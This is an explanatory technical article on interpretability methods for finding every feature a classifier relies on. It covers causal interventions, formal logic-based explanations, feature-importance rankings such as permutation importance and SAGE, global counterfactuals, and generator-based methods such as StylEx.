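# Global explanation methods for finding every feature a classifier relies on

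## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "bird" and "no bird" or loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a person. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the network chooses the class with the highest probability. With two classes, one logit is enough. A positive logit means "bird", a negative logit means "no bird", and the distance from zero measures the classifier's confidence.

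A feature, or attribute, is a property of the input that can vary, such as an applicant's income or the shape of an animal's ears. Researchers explain a classifier by finding which features drive its decisions. A local explanation accounts for one decision on one input, while a global explanation accounts for how the classifier decides across a set of inputs. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) consider global explanations more informative for judging robustness or deciding whether to deploy a classifier.

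Many local explanations take the form of a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that receives a different decision. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which describes an image generator built to produce counterfactuals, gives the example of a cat photograph in which enlarging the pupils lowers the probability of "cat" by 10%. People must be able to recognise the change. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly and often invisibly, also change the decision, but a person usually learns nothing from comparing them with the originals.

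A hypothetical bird detector is trained on photographs in which most of the birds stand in or near water. The trained network responds to a beak and to water in the background. Water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should not matter for the task.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature, alone or together with others, changes the classifier's output in a consistent way. To test whether the detector relies on water, one paints out only the water in many photographs and compares the logits before and after.

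Comparing the number of "bird" decisions in existing photographs with and without water takes less work, but it measures correlation and can give the wrong answer about whether a detector relies on water. Suppose a second detector responds only to beaks. If beaks and water tend to appear together in its photographs, its logit will tend to be higher when water is present, even though painting out the water would not change it.

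Goyal and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. For a feature C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier output f, the causal concept effect is

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over images and "do" means that someone sets the feature by hand instead of waiting for it to occur. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data the network ignored colour: recolouring a bar left its prediction unchanged, so the effect was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that scores concepts from the network's internal activations, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

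The same gap appears in text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One wording pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was associated with a particular label, with an odds ratio of 10. Editing the pattern out did not show that either of the two language models tested, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on it. Three other patterns affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models had learned from the same data. Studying the training data alone therefore cannot establish which features a given model relies on.

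The intervention formula averages signed changes, so a feature that raises the logit on half the images and lowers it on the other half can come out at zero. Using the absolute size of each change avoids this. The formula also assumes that one can change a feature while holding the rest fixed, but painting out a pond means painting in something else, such as grass, which is also a feature. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat their figures as measuring the effect of an edit, which may be larger than the contribution of the targeted feature.

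A classifier's reliance on a feature does not show that the feature causes the outcome in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream and drownings. Raising the ice-cream figure in the input may make a model predict more drownings, even though ice cream does not cause drowning.

### What a single counterfactual hides

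When the bird detector is shown a heron on a lawn, covering the beak changes its decision to "no bird". This is a valid counterfactual, and anyone who saw it would conclude that the detector relies on beaks. But it doesn't reveal that the detector also relies on water. A duck on a lake with its head under its wing would give the opposite impression, that the detector relies on water and not beaks.

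The problem is harder when both cues are present, as when a heron stands in a pond. The table gives the logit for two versions of the detector. In the first, the contributions of beak and water add up. In the second, either cue alone gives the same logit as both together.

| Beak | Water | Logit, cues add up | Logit, either cue is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 | 3 |
| no | yes | 1 | 3 |
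| yes | no | 1 | 3 |
| no | no | −3 | −3 |

Removing either cue alone leaves the decision at "bird" in both versions. An auditor who tests one feature at a time and watches only the decision will report that the detector relies on neither cue. In the first version, the logit would reveal the reliance, since it drops from 5 to 1. In the second, the logit doesn't change either, so the reliance shows only when both cues are removed together.

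Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown. One remedy is to test combinations of features, but twenty features already have more than a million combinations. Another is to add features as well as remove them. For example, when water is added behind a lawnmower, both versions of the detector output "bird" even though the image has no beak. Mueller was writing about components inside networks, and thought that strict redundancy might be uncommon there because causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

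In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) planted eight artificial shortcuts, including a coloured border and a tint, in photographs of cats and dogs, then trained a network on the images. A test that counted changed decisions found none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs, because when an edit scrambled one shortcut, the other seven kept the decision the same. A test that measured the size of the logit change found all eight.

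The wording of an edit can also hide reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliance on any of the 13 vocabulary features they tested in classifiers of film reviews. They had expected this, since the task measures sentiment words. But their edits had to preserve each review's verdict, so a negative review that lost one negative word still contained others. The result therefore rules out dependence on those particular words, but not on sentiment vocabulary as a whole.

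Many ordinary photographs contain more than one part that is enough for a classifier to reach its decision. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a search over 5,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for small parts that would by themselves keep at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one such part. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched more flexibly and got about 48% at the same confidence level. In one of their examples, the network labels a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". Two of the sufficient parts include a piece of the racket. A third shows the player's shorts, and the network is slightly more confident about this part than about either of the others. A tool that stopped at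 the first explanation could easily have returned a piece of the racket, which would have seemed satisfactory, and missed the shorts. These explanations are parts of single images, so a global list of features would still need to specify which property of the shorts matters to the classifier.

### Why heatmaps do not settle the matter

The most common visual explanation is the heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the pixels that mattered most to a decision. On the heron, it might highlight the beak. The auditor then knows where to look, but not whether the detector is responding to the beak's length, its yellow colour, its pointed outline or its contrast with the feathers behind it, because all of these occupy the same pixels.

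A heatmap marks an area of an image but may not show which property of that area the classifier relies on. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker called the Northern Flicker. The heatmap marks the bird's black eye and a red stripe on its head, but doesn't show whether the classifier used colour, shape or both. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), the maps for two face classifiers, one for pointy noses and one for big noses, look alike because both highlight the nose, even though the classifiers respond in opposite directions when the face changes. Heatmaps also can't mark size or overall colour, which have no location, and a map that marks an area does not show how to change it, as *Explaining in Style* points out.

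People guess at what heatmaps don't show. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier, and they were right 52% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Heatmaps also change what people pay attention to. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps talked more about legs and tails, and less about background and colour, than participants who did not. This shift is unhelpful to an auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on water, because water is part of the background.

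Heatmaps can also indicate a shortcut that the model does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, where they trained models on known artefacts. Heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation also did badly when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background.

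### Who needs the whole list

The full list of features a classifier relies on matters to whoever is responsible for its behaviour on future inputs. A refused loan applicant may want only one change that would get the loan approved, and a single counterfactual supplies it.

Shortcuts are the main reason to find every feature a classifier relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts examples of a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, another that recognised wolves by snow, and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the lungs. Test accuracy doesn't reveal these shortcuts, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut. The failure appears later, such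 as when the pneumonia detector is used at a hospital with different markers.

Finding and fixing only one shortcut can reduce a classifier's accuracy on some inputs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes, added a watermark to some of the pictures, and trained a network that came to rely on both background and watermark. Retraining it to ignore the background cut accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, and retraining it to ignore the watermark cut accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. In both cases, the cue that the network learned to ignore had favored the correct class and outweighed the misleading cue. A partial list of shortcuts is still useful, because accuracy on the group of pictures where the network did worst rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with one repair, 85.8% with the other, and 98.2% with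 both. In Alavi's theoretical model, one can stop fixing shortcuts once the proper feature outweighs all the remaining ones combined, but recognizing that point requires some idea of what remains.

### Three choices before the audit starts

The auditor first picks a vocabulary, the set of features that could appear on the list. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice can affect the result. In an influential earlier test, researchers gave networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and concluded that the networks favour texture. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up small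 contours, it kept 28%. A vocabulary with a single entry for "shape" would have missed the difference between the two shuffles. The comparison with texture is less certain, because by the team's own measurements smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

An audit cannot find features that its vocabulary cannot express. Ravuru and Srivastava write every feature as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text, which makes features easy to check but excludes topic and style. On one data set, none of their 95 candidates was significant, and they could not tell whether there were no features to find or only features that their code could not express.

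The second choice is the set of inputs. If every test photograph shows a heron in a pond, removing one cue at a time never changes the bird detector's decision, but removing the beak does change it when the heron is on a lawn. Reliance also varies with the kind of image used for training. When Burgert and colleagues trained one network design on different kinds of image, reliance on local shape was strongest for everyday photographs, reliance on colour for medical images, and reliance on texture for aerial and satellite images. A global explanation holds for the inputs used to produce it, so an auditor should name them.

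A definition of reliance also depends on how large an effect must be to count. Ravuru and Srivastava require the probability to change by at least 0.03, which Mueller would presumably count among the arbitrary thresholds common in this field. The result can depend on such thresholds. When Chockler and colleagues dropped the 90% confidence requirement and required only that the top label stay the same, the share of ImageNet pictures with more than one explanation rose from 48% to about 92%.

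Alavi sets the threshold experimentally, comparing the effect of each edit with that of null edits, which should not matter. The results depend on which null edits are used. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, when the null edits were flips, crops and colour changes. It confirmed none when placebos of that kind served as the null edits. For the bird detector, then, a fair test compares removing a pond with replacing it with a different pond.

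After writing down these choices, the auditor looks for candidate features. If the inputs already have names, as on a loan form, the auditor can use logic to define a relevant feature exactly and sometimes to produce an exact list. Images have no such names, so the auditor must get candidates from an image generator trained on the classifier, a set of deliberately different counterfactuals, concepts taken from the classifier's activations, or an AI agent that proposes features and tests them. The auditor then compares the result with the features found by adversarial search and checks what is missing, since a list can be enough to change every decision and still be incomplete. Finally, the auditor considers who reads the list and what they conclude from it.

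## Listing the features when the inputs already have names

When a classifier's inputs are the fields of a loan form, an auditor can use the field names to describe its features. If the classifier is also small enough, a logic solver can list exactly which fields the model relies on and prove that the list is complete. Researchers call this approach formal explainability.

Reading the list straight off the model is less reliable, even when the model looks transparent. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, examines a decision tree for noughts and crosses. One of its decisions follows a path of five tests, each on a different square, but two of those squares determine the outcome regardless of the other three. Linear scoring models have a similar problem. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs have weights of 4, 4 and 1, and an applicant needs 4 points. The third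 input never changes the outcome, because the other two add up to 0, 4 or 8, and one extra point isn't enough to raise 0 to 4. If the lender raises the requirement to 5 points and keeps the same weights, the third input decides every case in which the other two add up to 4.

### Two kinds of explanation for one decision

Suppose a lender's model approves an application if the applicant has a steady income (a) and a clean repayment record (b), or has a guarantor (c). The rule is "(a and b) or c". The form also asks whether the applicant owns a car (d), which the model does not use.

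An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the decision. As long as those features keep their present values, the decision stays the same whatever happens to the others. For a classifier κ and an input v, the set X must satisfy

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision while everything else stays put. The set Y must satisfy

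for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A set is "minimal" if no feature can be dropped from it without losing the property, even if another set with the property is smaller. The table lists both kinds of explanation for five applicants, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| a | b | c | Decision | Abductive sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | {a, b}, {c} | {a, c}, {b, c} |
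| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | {c} | {c} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | {b, c} | {b}, {c} |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | {a, c}, {b, c} | {c}, {a, b} |

The applicant in the first row has two independent grounds for approval, so getting a refusal requires removing the guarantor and either the income or the clean record.

Each abductive set in a row shares at least one feature with every contrastive set in that row. If {a, b} shared no feature with some contrastive set, one could hold a and b fixed, change the features in that set and get a refusal, which contradicts the guarantee. Conversely, fixing at least one feature from every contrastive set leaves no way to change the decision. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice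 versa. Marques-Silva notes that a feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one.

An auditor can therefore collect either kind of explanation, as long as the collection is complete. In the first row, for example, a counterfactual that removes the income and the guarantor leaves out the repayment record, and one that removes the repayment record and the guarantor leaves out the income.

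Abductive and contrastive explanations can differ greatly in size. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports explanations for 3,755 predictions by boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The median abductive explanation contained eight features, and the median contrastive explanation one. Someone who saw only the contrastive explanation would typically learn about one of at least eight features that bear on the decision.

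Their own method adds to each counterfactual the features that must stay fixed for the change to work. For example, the applicant in the fourth row has a steady income but no clean record or guarantor. A clean record would bring approval as long as the income stays steady, while a guarantor would bring approval regardless of the other fields. The first counterfactual therefore includes income, which appears in no abductive or contrastive explanation of the refusal.

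### From one decision to the whole classifier

Even a complete account of one decision can leave out features the model uses for others. For the applicant in the third row, who has only a guarantor, every explanation consists of c alone. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and necessary if it appears in all of them. The global list is the union of the relevant features over all possible inputs. For the lender's model, this list contains a, b and c but not car ownership.

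Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that this list is unique for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. The list is the minimal set of features whose values determine the decision on every input, and every feature outside it is redundant for every decision. A single decision, by contrast, can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal explanations, where n is the number of features.

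Their proof also shows that a feature belongs on the list exactly when changing that feature alone changes the decision for at least one input. Changing one feature at a time failed for the heron in a pond, but it works when the auditor can choose the input. For income, the input to choose is the applicant in the second row, who has a clean record and no guarantor.

The uniqueness result assumes that every combination of values is a possible input. Suppose that steady income and a clean repayment record always go together among real applicants. Then income and guarantor determine every real decision, and so do repayment record and guarantor. Restricting the solver to realistic inputs shortens the list, but two such lists are now possible, and each omits a feature that the model uses.

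A similar duality holds for whole classes. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) studies global explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a given decision for any input containing them. The lender's model has two for approval, "a = 1 and b = 1" and "c = 1". A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees some other decision, here "a = 0 and c = 0" or "b = 0 and c = 0". Every counterexample contradicts every global explanation on at least one feature. Unlike the adversarial examples constructed for neural networks, these counterexamples need not be close to any particular input.

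An auditor can thus describe the classifier by the conditions that guarantee one class or by those that guarantee the other. Marques-Silva's survey illustrates this with a small classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin. It always predicts "not a dolphin" if the animal has gills, or if it has few teeth and a length of 4 on a scale from 3 to 5. It always predicts "dolphin" if the animal has no gills and has either many teeth or a length other than 4. The data also record whether the animal has a beak, but none of these conditions includes it.

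### What an exact list costs

The standard procedure for finding one abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed. It frees one feature at a time and calls a solver to search for an input that agrees on the remaining fixed features but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the procedure fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. After one pass through the features, those still fixed form an abductive explanation.

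For the global list, the solver instead searches for any two inputs that agree on the fixed features but receive different decisions. Bassan and colleagues proved that this version returns the same list regardless of the order of the features, whereas the procedure for a single decision can return different explanations for different orders.

The number of solver calls is modest, but each call can be hard. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a feature is redundant. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Researchers know of no method that avoids exponential work on every coNP-complete problem, and believe Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

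| Model | Redundant for one decision | Redundant for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| Linear classifier | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Neural network | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision diagrams and neural networks, then, the global question is easier than the local one because the global explanation is unique, so the solver no longer has to search through exponentially many competing explanations. Linear classifiers are difficult because, as in the scoring example, finding out whether a small weight ever matters requires knowing whether some combination of the other weights lands just short of the threshold.

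Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. Marques-Silva points out that modern solvers routinely handle such problems when they involve logical formulas with millions of variables. Exact explanations have been harder to compute for neural networks. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva's *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* put the limit at networks with a few tens of ReLU units, the simple switching elements in most such networks.

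In their 2026 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues used 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. Their boosted-tree models had 50 trees per class. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, with 273 to 1,121 parameters, while image classifiers commonly have millions. On a laptop, finding a counterfactual together with the features that must stay fixed took 2.1 seconds on average for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks.

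Those times are for a single explanation. The same team also tried to list, for each decision of the tree models, all the counterfactuals that change the fewest features. The search did not finish within five minutes in 428 of the 3,755 cases. Among those that finished, the median number of counterfactuals was 19 and the largest was 17,697. Even a finished search may omit some of the features that matter, because it leaves out counterfactuals that change more features. Testing each feature for global redundancy avoids listing counterfactuals, but every test has to cover the whole input space.

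Limiting the search to a neighbourhood of the input makes larger networks manageable. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that any suitable tool for finding adversarial examples within a set distance can then replace the solver, with at most one call per feature. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) extended the approach to contrastive explanations and ran parts of the search in parallel.

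Limiting how far the inputs may change can remove features from the explanation. Both papers use a classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. At the point (1, 1, 1), the full abductive explanation contains all three features. If the total change may not exceed 1, only x₁ remains, because changes that small in x₂ and x₃ cannot alter the output. An auditor using the restricted version would have a proof about that neighbourhood but would not know that the classifier relies on x₂ and x₃.

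### Ranking features in larger models

An exact list doesn't show how much each feature matters. It includes a field that determines the output for one combination of answers in a million alongside a field that determines it for half of them. For larger models, auditors usually estimate each feature's importance and rank the results.

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the simplest method. The auditor measures the model's accuracy on a set of labelled rows, shuffles one column's values among the rows, and measures accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is that column's importance. Repeating the shuffle and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance.

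An audit that measures only accuracy can miss a feature the model relies on. If the model responds to a meaningless field, shuffling that field may correct as many decisions as it makes wrong, so accuracy stays the same. Counting the decisions that change avoids this problem.

Suppose each field on the loan form is "yes" for half the applicants, independently of the other fields. Shuffling the guarantor column changes 37.5% of the lender's decisions. Shuffling income or repayment record changes 12.5%, and shuffling car ownership changes none. The ranking agrees with the exact list and also shows that the guarantor matters three times as much as income or repayment record.

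SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, also takes account of what a feature contributes in combination with others. It starts with every feature hidden and measures the error of the model's average prediction. It then reveals the features one at a time in a random order and credits each with the reduction in error when it appears. The final score is the average credit over many orders and many rows:

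φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features already revealed and v(S) is the reduction in error that they achieve together.

In the loan example, the model approves 5/8 of applicants. Guessing 5/8 for everyone gives an average squared error of 15/64 against the model's own decisions. Revealing the guarantor first reduces this error by 9/64. Revealing income first reduces it by just 1/64, because income counts only when the repayment record is clean. Revealing income last reduces it by 4/64. Averaging over all orders gives the guarantor 69% of the total credit, income and repayment record about 16% each, and car ownership none.

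### When inputs move together

Real fields are rarely independent, and correlation can distort both methods. Huang and colleagues use a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of its first three inputs are 1 and never uses its fourth. When all the inputs are 1, the abductive sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so the exact list contains the first three inputs.

Suppose these three inputs are the verdicts of three credit agencies that always agree. Shuffling one agency's column changes no decisions, because the other two still form a majority. Permutation importance therefore gives each agency a score of zero, the same as the unused fourth input, although the agencies determine every decision. Shuffling the three columns together would reveal that the classifier relies on them, but the auditor must first suspect that the columns are related.

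Shuffling also creates rows that could never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model was not trained on such rows, and its behaviour on them may have little to do with its behaviour on real applicants. One remedy is to shuffle values only among rows that are otherwise alike. If three agencies agree perfectly, however, this changes no values, so the scores stay at zero.

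SAGE divides the credit equally among the three agencies. The credit it gives an unused input depends on how the auditor fills in the hidden features. The formal definition uses values that are likely given the revealed ones. If the fourth input were another copy of the agencies' verdict, it would receive a quarter of the credit, because revealing it also reveals the other three. In practice, software often takes the hidden values from random rows, regardless of the revealed values. The unused copy then receives nothing, but the model is again evaluated on impossible rows. The second version is better for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, though its scores partly reflect the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

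SAGE averages Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. SHAP, a popular tool, applies the same idea to single decisions, where it can rank inputs wrongly even when they are uncorrelated. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs. For the decision at (0, 0, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Yet input 4 gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, while input 3, which is in neither explanation, gets 0.083. Input 4 gets zero because revealing it raises the average output in some contexts and lowers it equally in others. The same cancellation can affect the causal concept effect.

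Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. The example is decisive against using them to list the features behind one decision. It is weaker evidence against using them for global ranking, because input 3 changes the function's output elsewhere, for instance at (1, 0, 0, 0), and so belongs on the global list. SAGE also avoids this cancellation when the inputs are independent and the auditor measures error against the model's own decisions, because an extra feature can then only reduce the error.

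### The smallest adequate set or every relevant feature

A ranking still needs a cut-off, which depends on the purpose. In *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (2007), Nilsson, Peña and colleagues separated two problems that people often treat as one. The first is to find the smallest set of features that allows the best possible predictions. The second, which they proved is much harder, is to find every feature that carries information about the outcome, alone or together with others.

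If three credit agencies always agree, one is enough for prediction, but all three are relevant. A lender who pays for each report wants only one, while an auditor looking for shortcuts, like the eight that Alavi planted, needs to find every relevant feature.

Boruta, a method that Kursa and Rudnicki published as a software package in 2010, looks for the larger set. It copies every column and shuffles each copy to break any link between the copy and the outcome. It then trains a random forest on the real and shuffled columns and computes an importance score for each. A real feature gets a hit when its score is higher than that of every shuffled copy. After many rounds, a statistical test confirms the features with more hits than chance would explain and rejects those with fewer. The shuffled columns set the threshold, much as null edits did in Alavi's tests.

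Boruta trains its own forests, so its list describes the data rather than the lender's model. An auditor can make the list reflect the model more closely by training the forests on the model's decisions instead of the recorded outcomes. Even then, Boruta may confirm a field that the model doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does, so the auditor should still change each confirmed field and rerun the original model.

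### Sets of actions for many people

Some methods with "global counterfactual" in their name instead look for a few changes that would give many people a better outcome. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki et al., 2026) defines the task in terms of actions, such as "raise education by two levels". A good set of actions works for a large share of the people the model refused, requires little effort from them on average, and is short enough to read. A user study supports the preference for short sets. Finding the best set is NP-hard, even in a simplified version that ignores effort.

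Earlier methods balance these aims differently. AReS, by Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), produces a two-level set of rules that assign changes to subgroups, but the rules may not cover everyone. GLOBE-CE, by Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), finds directions of change and lets each person move as far along them as necessary. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Kavouras and colleagues found that GLOBE-CE's default output amounted to 67 separate actions. When they limited it to three actions, it helped far fewer people and required larger changes.

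GLANCE first groups similar people and generates several possible actions for the centre of each group. It then repeatedly merges the two groups whose features and actions, taken together, are most similar, until the desired number remains, and keeps the best action for each. In the paper's experiments, it helped more people with smaller changes than the competing method in 57% of comparisons and did worse on both measures in 1%.

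A method can succeed at this task without revealing most of a model's features. Every applicant the example lender refuses lacks a guarantor and would be approved with one. If guarantors are easy to find, the ideal set contains only one action, getting a guarantor. That set leaves out income and repayment record, although the model relies on both.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that some of this conflict is unavoidable. They list nine properties one might want from a counterfactual explainer and prove that no explainer can satisfy certain combinations of them. In their example, a classifier recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It recommends the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise.

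The two routes to the mountain have no values in common, so no method can explain both with the same non-empty set of values present in each case. More generally, no explainer can meet all four of these conditions: it always returns an answer, the answer is never empty, it uses only values present in the input, and it gives the same explanation for all inputs with the same decision.

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation, two of them global. A global necessary reason is a set of values shared by every input that receives a given decision. The decision to go to the beach has one, a hot temperature, while the decisions to go to the mountain or the cinema have none. An auditor who collected only these reasons would list temperature but miss activity, which decides between the mountain and the cinema on every mild or freezing day.

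A global sufficient reason is a set of values that rules a decision out. For example, hot weather rules out the mountain, and so does a friend who likes reading. The full list of such reasons covers both temperature and activity, and for the lender's model it would cover income, repayment record and guarantor. These reasons are the same as the counterexamples in the 2019 duality, and listing them all can require the same exhaustive search.

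## Training an image generator to reveal the classifier's features

Logic-based methods can list the fields a loan model uses because someone named those fields in advance, but the bird detector receives only pixels. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, too many to read as a ranking. No single pixel consistently represents a beak either, since the pixel that falls on the beak in one photograph may fall on the sky in the next.

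An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on water can test this by painting the water out of images. One who has images labelled for a concept can measure that concept's causal effect on the classifier, as Goyal and colleagues did. But neither method will find a feature that nobody has thought of. To find one, the auditor needs a set of coordinates in which each number controls one visible property, and a way to turn changed coordinates back into an image.

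A generative model is a network that produces new images resembling its training images. Its input is a point in a latent space, the coordinate system it uses to represent images. Moving the point along one coordinate changes the image gradually, so the hair in a portrait might darken, for example. The auditor changes one coordinate, generates the new image and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier's output changes consistently over many images, the coordinate is a candidate feature, and comparing the images before and after the change shows what it is.

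### Separating what matters from what does not

An early version of this idea came from O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*. They divided the latent coordinates into causal factors α, which should affect the classifier's output Y, and other factors β, which should account for everything else in the image. They then trained a generator g to maximise

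I(α; Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the output. D measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of the real images X, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues preferred mutual information to an average effect because an average can miss part of a feature's influence when opposite changes cancel.

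The procedure for choosing the number of factors starts with only β factors and adds more until the images stop improving. It then converts β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ to keep the images realistic, and stops when the mutual information levels off.

For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, the generator had one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor altered the loops that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Changing the others altered the slant or thickness of the strokes without affecting the classifier's decision. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, the generator had two causal factors and four others. Replacing a causal factor with a random value reduced the classifier's accuracy substantially, while replacing one of the others had almost no effect.

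The method separates the features the classifier uses from those it ignores, but it may not separate the used features from one another. A single causal factor that added a beak and water together could account for nearly all of the bird detector's output. A second factor would then add little information, and the procedure would stop. Similarly, in the team's analysis of a simple classifier that requires two conditions to hold, the two causal factors point in nearly the same direction when λ is small and diverge only when λ is larger. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warned that explanation methods, including theirs, risk giving a "deceptively incomplete" understanding.

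### How StylEx trains its generator

In the 2021 paper *Explaining in Style*, Google researchers introduced *StylEx*, which applied the idea to realistic photographs. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network produces images while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

StyleGAN2 converts its latent vector, w, into several thousand numbers called style coordinates, which control the image from its overall layout to its fine detail. The space of these coordinates is called StyleSpace. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had already found that a single style coordinate often controls a single visible property, such as hair colour.

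StylEx adds an encoder, E, so that it can work with real photographs as well as generated ones. The classifier, C, stays fixed during training. For each training image x, StylEx joins the encoder's output, w = E(x), with the classifier's output, C(x), and converts them into style coordinates. The generator, G, is trained to reconstruct x from these coordinates, producing x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). Since the classifier's output is part of the generator's input, it can influence every style coordinate.

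Training then minimises the sum of several losses, or penalties.

| Loss | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | standard logistic GAN loss | images that the discriminator can tell from real ones |
| Path regularisation | taken from StyleGAN2 | uneven responses, where equal steps in w change the image by very different amounts |
| Pixel | ‖x′ − x‖₁ | differences in pixel values |
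| Perceptual | LPIPS(x, x′) | differences in what a separate vision network extracts from the two images |
| Encoding | ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ | differences in w when the encoder processes the reconstruction |
| Classifier | D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)] | differences in the classifier's output |

The last formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they are identical.

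Without the classifier loss, a generator can leave out details the classifier relies on. Suppose a spot of bleeding covers 0.1% of a photograph of the retina, and the generator fills that area with healthy tissue, so those pixels are off by half the brightness range. The average pixel error rises by only 0.0005. The adversarial loss may not rise, because a healthy retina also looks realistic. But if the classifier's probability of disease falls from 95% to 5%, the classifier loss rises from 0 to about 2.65.

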